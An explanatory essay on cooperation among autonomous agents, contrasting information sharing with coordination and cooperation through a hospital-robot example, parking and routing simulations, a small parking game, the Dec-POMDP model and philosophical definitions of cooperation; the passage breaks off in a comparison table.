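# Cooperation among autonomous agents: how it differs from sharing information, and how it is designed

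## What are agents, intentions, coordination and cooperation?

Cooperation among autonomous agents is a subject in computer science and robotics. The agents are machines and programs that make their own decisions and whose work brings them into contact, such as warehouse robots, automated cars at a junction, or programs that bargain over a purchase. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s called the field distributed artificial intelligence, but it is now usually called multi-agent systems. It borrows from economics, organisation theory and the philosophy of action because firms, offices and people painting a house together face many of the same problems.

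Machines can exchange a great deal of data without working together. Loke (2017) wrote that "Cooperation is not merely sharing of information" in *Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving vehicles that interact with each other and with pedestrians. The following sections examine what engineers must add to an exchange of messages to achieve cooperation, and how they can build it.

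A small example can introduce the vocabulary. Two delivery robots, A and B, work in a hospital where a 20-metre passage, too narrow for them to pass each other, joins two wings. A is carrying a parcel east and B is carrying one west. Both can move forwards or backwards at one metre per second. A enters at the west end, and ten seconds later B arrives at the east end.

### Agents, goals and principals

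An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to bring about some outcome, called its goal. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties of agents that most researchers could accept. An agent has autonomy (it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions), social ability (it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some language), reactivity (it responds in time to changes it perceives) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal). The delivery robots have all four. A sensor that opens a door when someone approaches is reactive but takes almost no initiative, and a remote-controlled robot lacks autonomy.

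An agent's goals come from its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, so it matters whether two agents have the same one. In the lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge notes that agents designed by different people may not have common goals, and so distinguishes benevolent agents from self-interested ones. If the hospital owns both robots, it cares about both parcels, and its engineers can program each robot to give way whenever that saves time overall. If B belongs to an outside courier firm, the firm may care only about its own parcel.

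Most pairs of agents have some interests in common and some in conflict. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes two extremes. Fully cooperative agents have the same utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is), and in the fully competitive case one agent can win only when another loses. The book's example of a case in between is two neighbouring shops whose owners both want a clean street but compete for the same customers. Robots with different owners are in a similar position at the passage, since neither gains from a blockage but each would do better if the other waited.

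### Plans and intentions

A plan is a course of action that an agent works out in advance. An intention is an action or outcome that the agent has settled on and will pursue unless it has reason to stop. The philosopher Michael Bratman has given the most influential account of how intentions shape an agent's later reasoning. His *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. Someone with this plan has to work out how to get a ticket. The plan rules out a ticket to Paris but leaves open details such as how to get from the airport to the house. It is also fairly stable, since reconsidering it every morning without new information would be a mistake.

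All of this applies to robot A. Once its software has settled on the passage, it can plan the rest of the trip around that choice, drop any errand that would need A elsewhere at the same time, and choose a lift later. One practical reason to build machines this way is that an agent has limited computing power, as Jennings (1993) points out in *Commitments and conventions*, so it cannot weigh its options for ever and must eventually settle on one.

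Jennings reports a precise definition, from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, of when an agent has reason to give up a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that the goal is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal is now true, that it never will be, or that the original motive for it has gone. So A keeps its intention to cross even if it discovers a slightly quicker route, but drops it on coming to believe that it is across, that a fire door has shut for good, or that the hospital has cancelled the delivery.

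An intention, in the sense used here, is a stored decision that continues to govern behaviour, and ascribing one to a delivery robot does not imply that the robot is conscious. Wooldridge and Jennings answer the objection that such a machine does not really believe or intend anything by quoting a test from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy held that ascribing an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand or predict what the machine does. The second condition matters more. We can coherently describe a light switch as an obliging agent that supplies current whenever it believes we want some, but this isn't useful because the mechanical description is simpler. For a robot whose route depends on thousands of lines of code, "it intends to cross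 first" may be the shortest accurate prediction available.

### Interdependence

Two agents are interdependent when the result of one agent's action depends on what the other does. Jennings gives two examples. When people build a house, decisions about the size and position of rooms affect the wiring and plumbing. Two mobile robots may collide and block a narrow exit if they try to go through it at the same moment.

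Malone and Crowston (1994) observe in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* that without interdependence there is nothing to coordinate. If A and B used separate corridors, neither would need to know about the other. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) sorts the dependencies that Malone and Crowston studied into three classes. Activities may share a resource, one may produce what another needs, or they may have to happen at related times. The passage is a shared resource. If A were carrying the key to a door on B's route, B would need the key before it could complete its delivery. If the two robots had to lift a cabinet together, they would have to coordinate their timing.

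Agents that share a passage have to settle on an order for going through it, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) gives N! possible orders for N robots, which means two orders for two robots and 120 for five. Often several of these orders would work well, but the robots get through only if they all act on the same one.

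### Communication and information sharing

In the first version of the story, A and B broadcast their positions and speeds several times a second, every message arrives, and both robots drive on. Five seconds after B enters, they stand face to face, with A 15 metres into the passage and B 5 metres in from the other end.

The robots have communicated, because each sent messages that the other received. They have also shared information, which means sending facts, observations or results to another agent, whatever the receiver then does with them. They shared their status, meaning facts about an agent or its surroundings at the present moment. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, proposes that communication succeeds when information reaches its recipient while it is still useful. The robots' communication met that standard,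 but the survey adds that communication does not determine how the recipient should act. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that receiving a message or sensing another robot does not amount to coordination. Coordination requires using the information to plan actions that depend on one another.

The robots are now in deadlock, which *Co-ordination in software agent systems* (Nwana, Lee and Jennings, 1996) defines as a state in which further action between the agents is impossible. Suppose the engineers try a crude repair and program each robot to back out when it meets an obstacle, pause, and try again. Both robots back out, pause for the same time, and come back in. Nwana and colleagues call this livelock, a state in which the agents keep acting but make no progress.

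Status messages can help agents coordinate if the agents share a rule for acting on them. If both robots had followed the rule "never enter an occupied passage", A's broadcast position alone would have kept B outside. A rule that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it is called a convention. The robots had neither a convention nor any other way to use A's position to decide who should go first.

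### Coordination

In the second version, A sends one more message before B reaches the passage, telling B that it will go through first. B stops at the east end, waits ten seconds until A has come out, and then crosses. B would have driven in without this message about A's intention, but now the two crossings don't conflict.

This is coordination, which means choosing actions based on what others do or intend, so that the actions fit together. Malone and Crowston's shorter definition, "managing dependencies between activities", is still used more than thirty years later. *Observe, Share, or Predict? (2026)*, a study of paired language-model agents (agents whose decisions a large language model makes), adopts this definition and takes it to mean avoiding duplicated work, aligning in time and dividing up the subtasks. Nguyen and colleagues instead divide coordination into four kinds of compatibility.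 Exclusion keeps two robots from claiming the same space at once. Precedence makes one action wait for another to finish, synchronisation makes actions happen together, and agreement gives all participants the same decision. B's wait provides exclusion and precedence, and it works because both robots follow the same order, which is agreement.

Coordination does not require goodwill. Nwana and colleagues remark that if you step out of the way of someone running towards you, you have coordinated your actions with the runner's but have not cooperated. B may also be coordinating without cooperating. Waiting ten seconds at the entrance delays B less than a blocked passage would, so a robot whose only goal was to deliver its own parcel would wait too.

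### Cooperation

The third version returns to the blocked passage, where A has 5 metres to go and B has 15. One of them has to reverse. If B backs out, it spends five seconds reversing and another five regaining the lost ground, so it loses ten seconds, while A follows it out and loses nothing. If A backs out, A loses 30 seconds and B loses nothing. B would therefore do best for itself by standing still in case A backs out. Instead, B reverses and loses ten seconds so that A can finish.

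This is cooperation, meaning coordination that serves a common goal or helps the other agents reach theirs. Which half of the definition applies depends on the principals. Two hospital robots share the goal of delivering both parcels with as little delay as possible, so losing ten seconds is better than losing 30. A courier firm's robot that backed out for the hospital's robot would be helping with a goal that was not its own. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) describes a comparable case, in which two robots build separate towers from bricks of different colours and one passes the other a brick of the colour it needs. Help is easier to see when the helper loses something by it, but the definition doesn't require a loss, so passing on a brick that was in the helper's way would also count.

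Researchers dispute whether helpful behaviour of this kind is enough for cooperation or whether the agents must also intend to act together. Doran and colleagues called usage of the word "at best unclear and at worst highly inconsistent", and both 2026 robotics surveys still find it inconsistent. The definition here is a working one.

### Depending on an intention and depending on a result

An agent can depend on another agent's intentions (what it will do) or on its results (what it has done or found out). An agent reports an intention when it says "I will go through first", and a result when it says "I am out of the passage" or "the door at the west end is locked".

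Agents most need each other's results when one agent's work builds on another's. Nwana and colleagues describe two agents that must stack three blocks, with A on B and B on C. The second agent cannot place A until the first has put B on C, so knowing that the first intends to do so is not enough. Results can also help agents whose tasks do not depend on each other. Jennings gives the example of searching a large area for a lost object, where one agent's findings can help another so much that two agents finish more than twice as fast as one.

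An agent's status is a poor guide to its intention. In another of Jennings's examples, one robot sees a second robot heading for exit 2, infers that it will leave that way, and chooses exit 1 for itself. But the second robot is only going to fetch something near exit 2, and it intends to leave by exit 1. The first robot observed the movement accurately but inferred the wrong intention from it, so both robots end up at the same exit.

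The two kinds of dependence also differ in what can go wrong. A report of a result may be false, or out of date if someone has since unlocked the door. With an intention, the sender may change its mind, so the receiver needs some idea of how firm the intention is and whether the sender will give notice before dropping it. But knowing an intention gives the receiver time to plan. If B learns of A's intention while B is still far from the passage, it can slow down to arrive just as A comes out, or make another delivery on the way. If A reported only the result, B would not learn that the passage was free until it was already free, and could not plan ahead.

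Most practical arrangements use both. B stops at the east end because of an intention and starts again because of a result. Suppose that the hospital cancels A's delivery just after A has announced that it will go first, and A turns round and leaves by the west end without sending a message. A had a good reason to drop its intention, but B is still waiting to hear that A has come out at the east end. That message will never arrive, so B will wait at an empty passage until A, or someone else, tells it that the crossing has been cancelled.

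## Why is sharing information not enough?

The two hospital robots ended up face to face although each knew exactly where the other was. Loke's remark that cooperation is more than sharing information is based on a handful of computer simulations of the same problem on a larger scale, among cars looking for parking. In some of them, cars told each other which spaces were free, which did little to shorten the search. In another, cars also told each other where they meant to park and settled who would give way, which cut the time to park by up to 25%.

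### News of free spaces

Drivers looking for a space can make up more than a third of the traffic in a crowded city centre. In *Het verbeteren van stedelijk parkeren door betere informatie*, Tasseron, Martens and van der Heijden (2013) tested one possible remedy, sharing information about free spaces, on a simulated street grid. When a car with a radio left its space, it broadcast a message, which every equipped car within 200 metres received and passed on. A car that wanted to park ranked the reports it had received, mainly by each space's distance from its destination and current position, and drove to the best one. If another car had got there first, it tried the next space on its list, and when the list ran out it circled the block like any other car. No car could reserve a space. In a second series of runs, every space had a sensor that announced the space for as long as it stayed empty.

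The streets were between 90% and 100% full at the start, and cars left as fast as new ones arrived. Informed cars' search time hardly changed, although Tasseron and colleagues had expected it to fall. Ordinary cars took slightly longer than before. The average search time for all cars rose by as much as 10%, in the runs with full streets and radios in 80% of cars. On full streets, the share of cars that failed to park within ten minutes rose from 5.5% to about 8%, or about 7% with sensors. One reason was that informed cars tended to pass up empty spaces on the way to a reported one, where they met other cars that had received the same report.

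The information did shorten the average walk from car to destination. The walk was 55% shorter when every car had a radio and the streets were full, and with sensors it became shorter at every level of occupancy.

The result for search time also depends on when the search is counted as starting. The simulation counted from 300 metres before the destination, where every car slowed to 14 km/h to look for a space, but a driver who already knows of a free space doesn't need to slow down there. If an informed car's search is counted only from when it finds its chosen space occupied, the average search time falls from 125 seconds to 14 on streets that are 90–95% full, and from 232 to 114 on full streets. This weakens the claim that the information was useless, although informed cars on full streets still searched for nearly two minutes after finding their chosen space taken.

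Loke cites a later version of this work by the same researchers, *The Potential Impact of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication on On-Street Parking Under Heterogeneous Conditions* (2016), which adds streets with uneven demand. Reports from other cars again shortened only the walk, but reports from sensors cut the search time of informed cars, especially where demand was uneven.

Another set of simulations that Loke cites had mixed results. Kokolaki (2014) describes the design in *Information dissemination and consumption in competitive networking urban environments*. Cars looked for 25 spaces scattered over a grid 1.2 kilometres square. Some searched blindly, some swapped records of spaces whenever they came within 70 metres of each other, and some asked a central server, which reserved the nearest free space for each car in order of request. When destinations were spread evenly over the grid,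 cars that swapped records always found a space sooner, drove less and parked closer to their destinations than cars that searched blindly. But swapping also gives cars the same records, and cars with the same records and similar destinations drive to the same spaces. Kokolaki, Karaliopoulos and Stavrakakis (2012), in *Leveraging information in vehicular parking games*, recall that a full exchange of information could increase competition in this way until the search became inefficient.

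Some designers have responded by having cars share less information. In one scheme that Loke describes, a car passes on only information it has no use for. In another, which Kokolaki and colleagues mention, a car leaving a parking space tells only selected cars nearby.

### Announcing where each car will park

The 25% figure comes from CoPark, a system in which cars receive some initial information about free spaces when they reach the gate of a car park, and then negotiate with each other. Using a different measure, Aliedani, Loke and colleagues (2016) report in *Investigating vehicle-to-vehicle communication for cooperative car parking* that the average search time was up to 57% shorter with cooperation than without it.

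*Robust cooperative car‑parking* (Aliedani, Loke and Glaser, 2020) describes a later version of the system, which divides the car park into areas of equal size. Each car first chooses the area nearest its destination building and broadcasts that choice. If two cars choose the same area, they compare their distances from it, and the more distant car works out whether there will be room for both. If not, it picks a different area, weighing the likely number of free spaces against the length of the walk and the drive. Within an area, the cars choose particular spaces, and the more distant car again gives way. A car that has information that an area is full can also warn another car that has chosen it and suggest an alternative.

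The messages therefore carry intentions as well as facts, and the cars share a convention for what to do when two intentions clash.

The difference between the 25% and the disappointing results for street parking should not all be credited to intentions, though. The streets were almost full, whereas the car park simulated in 2020 had 120 free spaces for 80 or 100 cars, so a car that gave way could always find another space. Aliedani and colleagues also compared their cars with drivers who made straight for the spaces nearest the building, however long that took. A fairer test of intentions would compare them with cars that shared only facts.

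Deciding which car gets which space seems to help less on crowded streets. *Urban parking space reservation through bottom-up information provision* (2017) reports a simulation in which cars could reserve kerbside spaces. Users spent less time searching, but other drivers' search time rose by nearly as much. *The Impact of Bottom-Up Parking Information Provision in a Real-Life Context* describes a simulation of Antwerp in which information and reservations shortened the walk but hardly changed search time, except in zones with high occupancy. A reservation stops two cars from driving to the same space, but it does not add a space, and drivers outside the system may find fewer left.

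Gains can be larger where one system controls all the cars. *Parking of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) compares several ways of assigning spaces to a fleet and reports parking times up to 43.8% shorter than those recorded in a real car park. Part of that gain came from automating the driving.

### Choosing routes together

Cars also compete for roads. If every driver takes the shortest route, it fills up. Loke cites a system called CARAVAN, in which cars that meet near a junction divide the available routes among themselves. These cars reached their destinations up to 30% sooner than cars that all took the shortest route.

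*Cooperative vehicles for robust traffic congestion reduction* (Desai, Loke and Desai, 2017) describes a procedure in which cars approaching a junction send each other their preferred routes by radio. Each car then works through twenty possible deals on its own computer. In a deal, it may take another route, swap routes with another car, or take over another car's route and move that car elsewhere. It keeps a deal only if it does not lower the group's total utility, a measure that combines drivers' preferences with a penalty for congestion. The cars then share their results and adopt the allocation with the highest total utility. They need radio contact only at the beginning and the end, which suits vehicles that may be out of range a few seconds later.

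In earlier tests, this cut travel time by 21–43% when traffic was below the network's capacity and by 13–17% when it was above. No car planned for the whole network, but repeated agreements among small groups were enough to spread the traffic out. The reductions grew with the number of junctions where cars could negotiate.

The comparison again favors CARAVAN, because cars that all follow the shortest route don't use traffic news. The savings were larger when CARAVAN had real-time information than when it had only static information, so the real-time information clearly contributed. The simulations also involved fewer than a hundred cars at a time.

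### When only some cars take part

No city will replace all its cars at once, so it matters whether these systems work when most cars can't use them. Desai and colleagues found that on a road network modelled on part of Melbourne, travel time fell by 18–21% when a quarter of the cars had CARAVAN, and by 27–37% when half or more had it. But on a grid modelled on the city's business district, equipping a quarter of the cars made no difference, and with half equipped, travel still took 20–34% longer than with all of them equipped.

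Parking showed a similar pattern. In the 2020 car park, cooperating cars found spaces much faster than the others, and the average for all cars improved as more of them took part. The benefit to the cooperating cars stopped growing once about 50% of cars took part. Loke concludes from the routing work and from *Cooperative car parking using vehicle-to-vehicle communication* (Aliedani and Loke, 2018) that some cooperation is better than none, with gains appearing at participation rates of 40–70%. That seems fair, except that the business-district grid suggests a minimum participation rate below which cooperation brings no gain. Loke helped design both systems, so these results do not come from independent groups.

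### Two cars and two spaces

True and useful information can leave a group worse off. For example, cars A and B each want to park. The near space is worth 10 to either car, and the far space is worth 6. If both cars drive to the same space, each has an even chance of getting it, and the car that misses out goes to the other space and loses 3 in wasted time and fuel.

At first only A knows of the near space. A takes it, B takes the far one, and the total is 10 + 6 = 16. Now A tells B. The table gives each car's expected result, with A's first.

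| | B heads for the near space | B heads for the far space |
|---|---|---|
| **A heads for the near space** | 6.5 and 6.5 (total 13) | 10 and 6 (total 16) |
| **A heads for the far space** | 6 and 10 (total 16) | 6.5 and 6.5 (total 13) |

When both cars race for the near space, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 6 − 3 = 3, an average of 6.5. B would get only 6 by leaving the near space to A, so it races. If it expected A to go to the far space, it would have even more reason to choose the near one. The same holds for A, so each car does best by heading for the near space whatever the other does, and the total falls from 16 to 13. The news has raised B's expected result from 6 to 6.5 and cut A's from 10 to 6.5, which gives A a reason not to share such news next time.

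Agreeing on who goes where restores the total of 16. If the cars toss a coin for the near space, each expects 8 before the toss, which is better than racing. But the agreement has to hold after the toss. The losing car would get 6 by keeping the agreement and could still expect 6.5 by racing, so a self-interested car would break it.

Whether sharing information is enough depends on the penalty for losing a race. If the penalty were 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth only 5.5 on average, and a car that knew the other was heading for the near space would go to the far one out of self-interest. A's announcement of its intention would then be enough, as it would be for any penalty above 4. Below 4, the cars also need something that makes them keep to the arrangement, such as a common goal or an enforceable promise.

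Kokolaki and colleagues analyse a game of the same kind with many drivers. There are R cheap spaces on the street and a dearer car park with room for everyone. A driver who tries for the street and fails pays for the car park and for the wasted trip as well. Drivers keep joining the race until the number of racers reaches about

R × (cost of failing − cost of a street space) ÷ (cost of failing − cost of the car park).

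For the two-car example, with one near space and values in place of costs, this formula gives (10 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or about 2.3, so two cars will race and a third would stay out.

Suppose instead that 500 drivers want 50 street spaces, and that a street space costs 1, the car park 2 and a failed attempt 3. The formula gives 100 drivers racing for the 50 spaces. Fifty drivers then have a cost of 1, fifty a cost of 3 and the other 400 a cost of 2, for a total of 1,000. The total would be the same if nobody used the street, so the race wipes out the whole benefit of the street spaces. A planner who sent only 50 drivers to the street would reduce the total to 950. Economists call the ratio of the total cost in the worst outcome of self-interested choice to the lowest possible total the price of anarchy. Here it is about 1.05, and it is higher when street spaces are a larger share of what drivers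 need.

The game also has what Kokolaki and colleagues call less-is-more effects. Suppose 250 drivers are looking for a space but know only that there may be as many as 500 of them. If each prepares for the worst case, each races with a probability of one in five, and on average 50 cars compete for the 50 spaces, which is ideal. If the drivers knew the true figure, each would race with a probability of two in five, and on average 100 would compete. The model assumes perfectly rational drivers, which Kokolaki and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption, so the exact numbers mean little for real streets.

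### When sharing information is enough

In other situations, sharing information provides most of the benefit. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* describes a simulated roundabout without traffic lights, where an automated car learned the intended paths of the vehicles around it. In the heaviest traffic, this reduced the chance that it had to stop at the entrance from 70% to 35%. The car only had to find a gap, without negotiating with anyone, and knowing where the others were going made gaps easier to see.

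There is also a general result about when full information solves a team's problem. It uses a mathematical model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model has the following parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a set S of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, so that at every step the team performs a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ)
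- a function P(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a changes state s into state s′
- a set of observations Ωᵢ for each agent i, and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number for the whole team at each step.

The process is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. It is partially observable because an agent's observations may not reveal the state, and decentralised because each agent must act on its own observations. A policy specifies an agent's action after every sequence of observations it might make. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

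Planning cooperation is hard because each agent must allow for everything the others may have seen. Suppose there are two agents, each with two possible actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face seven different histories (one before it observes anything, two after its first observation and four after its second), so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has more than two billion possible policies.

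*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adds messages to a model of this type. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and then act. A message can change the receiver's beliefs but has no direct effect on the world. Suppose that sending messages carries no penalty, and that messages arrive at once and are always correct. Every agent can then broadcast each observation as it makes it, so that all the agents hold the same record of all observations. The joint policy can assign a joint action to each possible record. Each agent looks up the joint action for the current record and performs its own part.

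The team now faces the same problem as a single agent that has all the sensors and controls all the motors. Sending so much information does no harm, because messages carry no penalty and the policy doesn't have to use all of it.

Pynadath and Tambe measure how much free communication simplifies the search for the best policy. Without communication, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size. Free communication makes it PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent that cannot see everything. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are easier, though large ones can still be impractical to solve.

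Information is enough for this team because the model includes things the parking cars lacked, including a shared reward. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents with a common goal and no private ones, so each member wants what is best for the whole. If A and B both cared about the total in the two-space example, B would compare 16 with 13 and leave the near space to A. More information could never lower the best total such a team can reach.

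A shared reward also removes any motive to lie. The car park simulations show that agents without one can gain by lying. Aliedani and colleagues programmed some of the 80 cars to tell rivals that a desirable area was full. When 30% of the cars lied, the liars parked closer to the building than honest cars did. This advantage shrank as more cars lied, and disappeared when 80% did.

Solving the Dec-POMDP also means choosing a single joint policy, or plan, for the whole team, and the agents have to know which plan that is. In the two-space example, two plans reach the total of 16, one with A in the near space and one with B in it. Even if both cars know every fact and care only about the total, each may follow the plan that gives it the near space. They then race, and the total is 13 again. Two cars can avoid this with a simple rule, such as giving the near space to whichever is closer, provided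 they both use it.

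## Is cooperation a matter of behaviour or of intention?

In the hospital passage, robot B backed out and lost ten seconds so that robot A could finish its delivery. Suppose B had instead turned back because its battery was low. It would have made the same movements, and A would have got through just as soon. Someone who treats cooperation as a kind of intention can say that B did not cooperate in the second case, but someone who treats it as a kind of behaviour has to judge both cases alike.

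Four researchers debated the question in 1996 at a British workshop on the foundations of multi-agent systems. The report by Doran and colleagues sets out three positions. Stan Franklin's was the broadest, Tim Norman's was the narrowest, and Jim Doran's was in between. The fourth panellist, Nick Jennings, had written about the commitments that Norman's position relied on.

### Franklin's typology

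Franklin sorted multi-agent systems by the agents' agendas, or what each agent is trying to do. A system is independent if each agent pursues its own agenda without regard to the others. If the agendas are also unrelated, as when one program filters email and another gathers information from the web, there is no cooperation. But Franklin held that independent agents can sometimes cooperate without intending to, in which case the cooperation is emergent.

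*From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, by Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, describes an experiment in which up to five robots with scoops gathered 81 pucks that lay in a regular grid in an arena 2.5 metres square. Each robot drove straight ahead until it met an obstacle, then turned away at a random angle. When it was pushing three or more pucks, it backed away from them and set out in a new direction. The robots sent no messages and had no information about where to build a heap. They still collected all 81 pucks into one heap, because large heaps tended to gain pucks and small heaps tended to lose them. The robots seemed to an observer to be working together, but each was only carrying out its own routine.

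In the other branch of the typology, cooperating is part of the agents' agendas. Cooperation is communicative if the agents deliberately exchange signals to cooperate. They may plan their actions jointly or negotiate, which Franklin described as joint planning with some competition added. Cooperation is non-communicative if each agent watches the others and reacts to them, as lionesses do on a hunt.

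### Doran's two conditions

Doran defined cooperation by what the agents' actions achieve. An observer first assigns goals to the agents. These may be implicit, so that nothing in an agent's program need represent them. The agents cooperate if their actions meet at least one of two conditions:

- **Common goal:** the agents share a goal that none of them could achieve alone, and their actions tend to achieve it.
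- **Mutual help:** the agents' actions enable or achieve other agents' goals as well as their own.

Two robots that carry a large object together meet the common-goal condition. A tower-building robot that passes a brick to a robot building a tower of another colour meets the mutual-help condition. The definition's wording applies to the actions of each agent, which suggests that help must go both ways, but Doran counted the brick example as cooperation even though only one robot helps the other.

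Whether agents count as cooperating does not depend on what goes on inside them, but their internal processes matter to their designers, so Doran classified agents by the process that leads them to cooperate. Some react. Others compare combinations of actions that they and their partners might perform. A third group has an explicit concept of cooperation and can decide to cooperate before having any particular action in mind.

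Doran also used the tower-builders to illustrate four ways in which cooperation can fail:

- No helpful action is available, because neither robot can move bricks of the other's colour.
- The robots could help but lack the information to do so, because they cannot detect bricks of the other colour.
- They have the information, but their decision procedures do not select helpful actions.
- They help each other, but spend so long thinking about it that the towers fail anyway.

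Sharing information can solve only problems caused by a lack of information, but the cars that raced each other to the same parking space lacked a procedure for deciding which car would get which space.

### Norman's requirement

Norman began with a dictionary definition of cooperating as acting with others for a common purpose and common benefit. People who share a purpose are cooperating only if they also intend to act together, through a commitment to the joint activity. In an example Norman took from Bratman, two people are painting the same house and both want it painted, but they are not cooperating if neither knows about the other, or if they know but don't care.

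An agent needs some internal state to hold such an intention. Norman therefore denied that agents can cooperate if their purpose exists only in how their designers built them, as with the puck-gathering robots. Engineers could still design such agents to coordinate effectively.

Norman also argued that an outside observer cannot tell whether agents are cooperating just by watching them. For example, a lorry in the middle lane of a motorway moves to the inside lane as a car approaches from behind. The car's driver takes this as cooperation, but the lorry driver may not have seen the car and may be preparing to leave at the next exit.

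Agents can intend to act together without goodwill. In another of Norman's examples, one airline flies between London and foreign cities, and another flies within the UK. They agree to sell joint journeys, such as Paris to Edinburgh, that neither could offer alone. Each wants to make a profit, and a third airline that already flies that route will probably lose revenue, but the two partners are still cooperating because they have committed to a common purpose.

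By contrast, Norman did not count a paid surveyor as cooperating. An agent that has agreed to design a computer network cannot survey the site, so it pays another agent to do it. The surveyor knows what the survey is for, and both agents gain, but only the agent that hired it has the finished design as a goal. If the two belonged to one organisation and were pursuing its goals, the same survey would count as cooperation.

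### Bratman's account of acting together

Norman's concept of an intention to act together comes from Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity. Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) lists its three defining features. In mutual responsiveness, each participant adjusts to what the other does and intends. Commitment to the joint activity means that each intends, for example, that the two of them paint the house, not just to do a share of the painting. Commitment to mutual support means that each is prepared to help the other play their part.

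Bratman added that the participants' subplans must mesh, meaning that they can all be carried out together. If one painter plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue, their subplans don't mesh, although both intend to paint it together. The subplans need not be identical, so one painter may have no view on which brushes to use. All this must also be common knowledge, so that each participant knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

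The commitment to help can be slight. People often help only in exchange for something, and Bratman required only a willingness to help in at least some circumstances that matter to the activity. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out a later version of the theory, in which the participants' intentions depend on each other, so that each persists only while the other does.

Two hospital robots carrying a cabinet would come close to meeting these conditions if each slowed down when the other did, planned a route the other could follow, and took more of the weight when its partner's motor weakened. Each would also need to represent the carrying as something they were doing together. Hoffman values the ideas of mutual responsiveness, mutual support and meshing subplans, but doubts that one agent can intend another's actions. Hoffman allows that this disagreement may be about wording. Formal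 theories of joint intention replace such descriptions with exact conditions on what each agent believes and is committed to.

### Cooperation without a shared intention

In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr rejects the assumption that cooperation requires a shared intention, starting with the example of a large firm. An assembly-line worker can cooperate with colleagues without caring about the firm's profits, or even knowing what part the work plays in production. One reply is that the firm as a whole has an intention, which its employees share collectively. But in a firm whose director makes every decision alone, the only overall intention is the director's, and the employees can still cooperate.

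In a second example, which involves no organisation, Claude is on a climbing wall when Dominique, a friend who wants to practise instructing, starts calling out which holds to use. Claude would rather be left alone but follows the instructions to avoid upsetting Dominique. Salomone-Sehr holds that they are cooperating, although only Dominique intends the lesson.

People can also share an intention without cooperating. Two footballers, Azealia and Bryn, will fail to score if each tries to outshine the other. Bryn exploits this by taking most of the glory, and Azealia goes along with it. Both intend to score in a way that lets Bryn outshine Azealia, but Bryn is taking advantage of Azealia. If Bryn had used threats, it would be stranger still to call this cooperation. The example counts against the view that a shared intention is always enough for cooperation, but it does not refute Bratman,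 who treats shared cooperative activity as only one kind of shared intentional activity.

Salomone-Sehr proposes that agents cooperate if and only if their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and no participant undermines another's agency, for example by coercion or exploitation. People who pick up bottles on the same beach without regard to one another are not cooperating, because their activities do not interlock. Two boxers in a clinch are not cooperating either, because each adjusts to the other only to frustrate him. Commuters who weave through a crowded station without colliding do cooperate. Salomone-Sehr sees it as a strength that the definition includes commuters, though critics might call it too weak for that reason, and points out that station staff might well thank such passengers for their cooperation.

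The common purpose may belong to someone other than the agents themselves. If a supervisor gives several workers instructions that serve a single project, their activities interlock even if none of them has heard of the project. The same is true of warehouse robots whose dispatcher gives each one its next job. The condition about agency is harder to apply to machines, because it isn't obvious what would undermine a robot's agency. Deception might, and if it does, the cars in Aliedani's simulation that falsely told rivals a desirable area was full would not count as cooperating.

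### Hoc's definition

The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc designed a definition of cooperation for people who work with machines. An early version appears in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, a paper that draws on studies of air traffic control. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and each tries to detect and deal with this interference. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, takes up Hoc's 2001 version, in which the agents manage interference to make each other's work easier, or to advance a common task if they have one.

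Hoc treats a driver and a car's automation as separate agents whose interference is positive when they check each other's actions and negative when they conflict. Hoc's definition of cooperation does not require a common goal, so it suits agents that have different jobs but keep getting in each other's way.

Hoc requires more of an agent than Doran does, because the agent must be trying to manage the interference, but less than Bratman does, because it need not intend a joint activity. Hoc's definition also covers much of what Malone and Crowston call coordination, including B's wait at the end of the passage, even if B waits only for the sake of its own parcel.

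### Five cases

The table applies the six definitions to the same five cases. A star marks a verdict that the panellist gave in 1996. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are open to argument.

| | Robots gather pucks | Lorry changes lane, unaware of the car | Two people paint one house, unaware of each other | Tower-building robot passes a brick | Paid surveyor |
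|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Franklin** | Yes, emergent* | No, the agendas are unrelated | Yes, emergent | Yes, if helping is on its agenda | Yes, through negotiation |
| **Doran** | Yes, depending on the goal assigned | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| **Norman** | No | No* | No* | Only if they have agreed to build together | No* |
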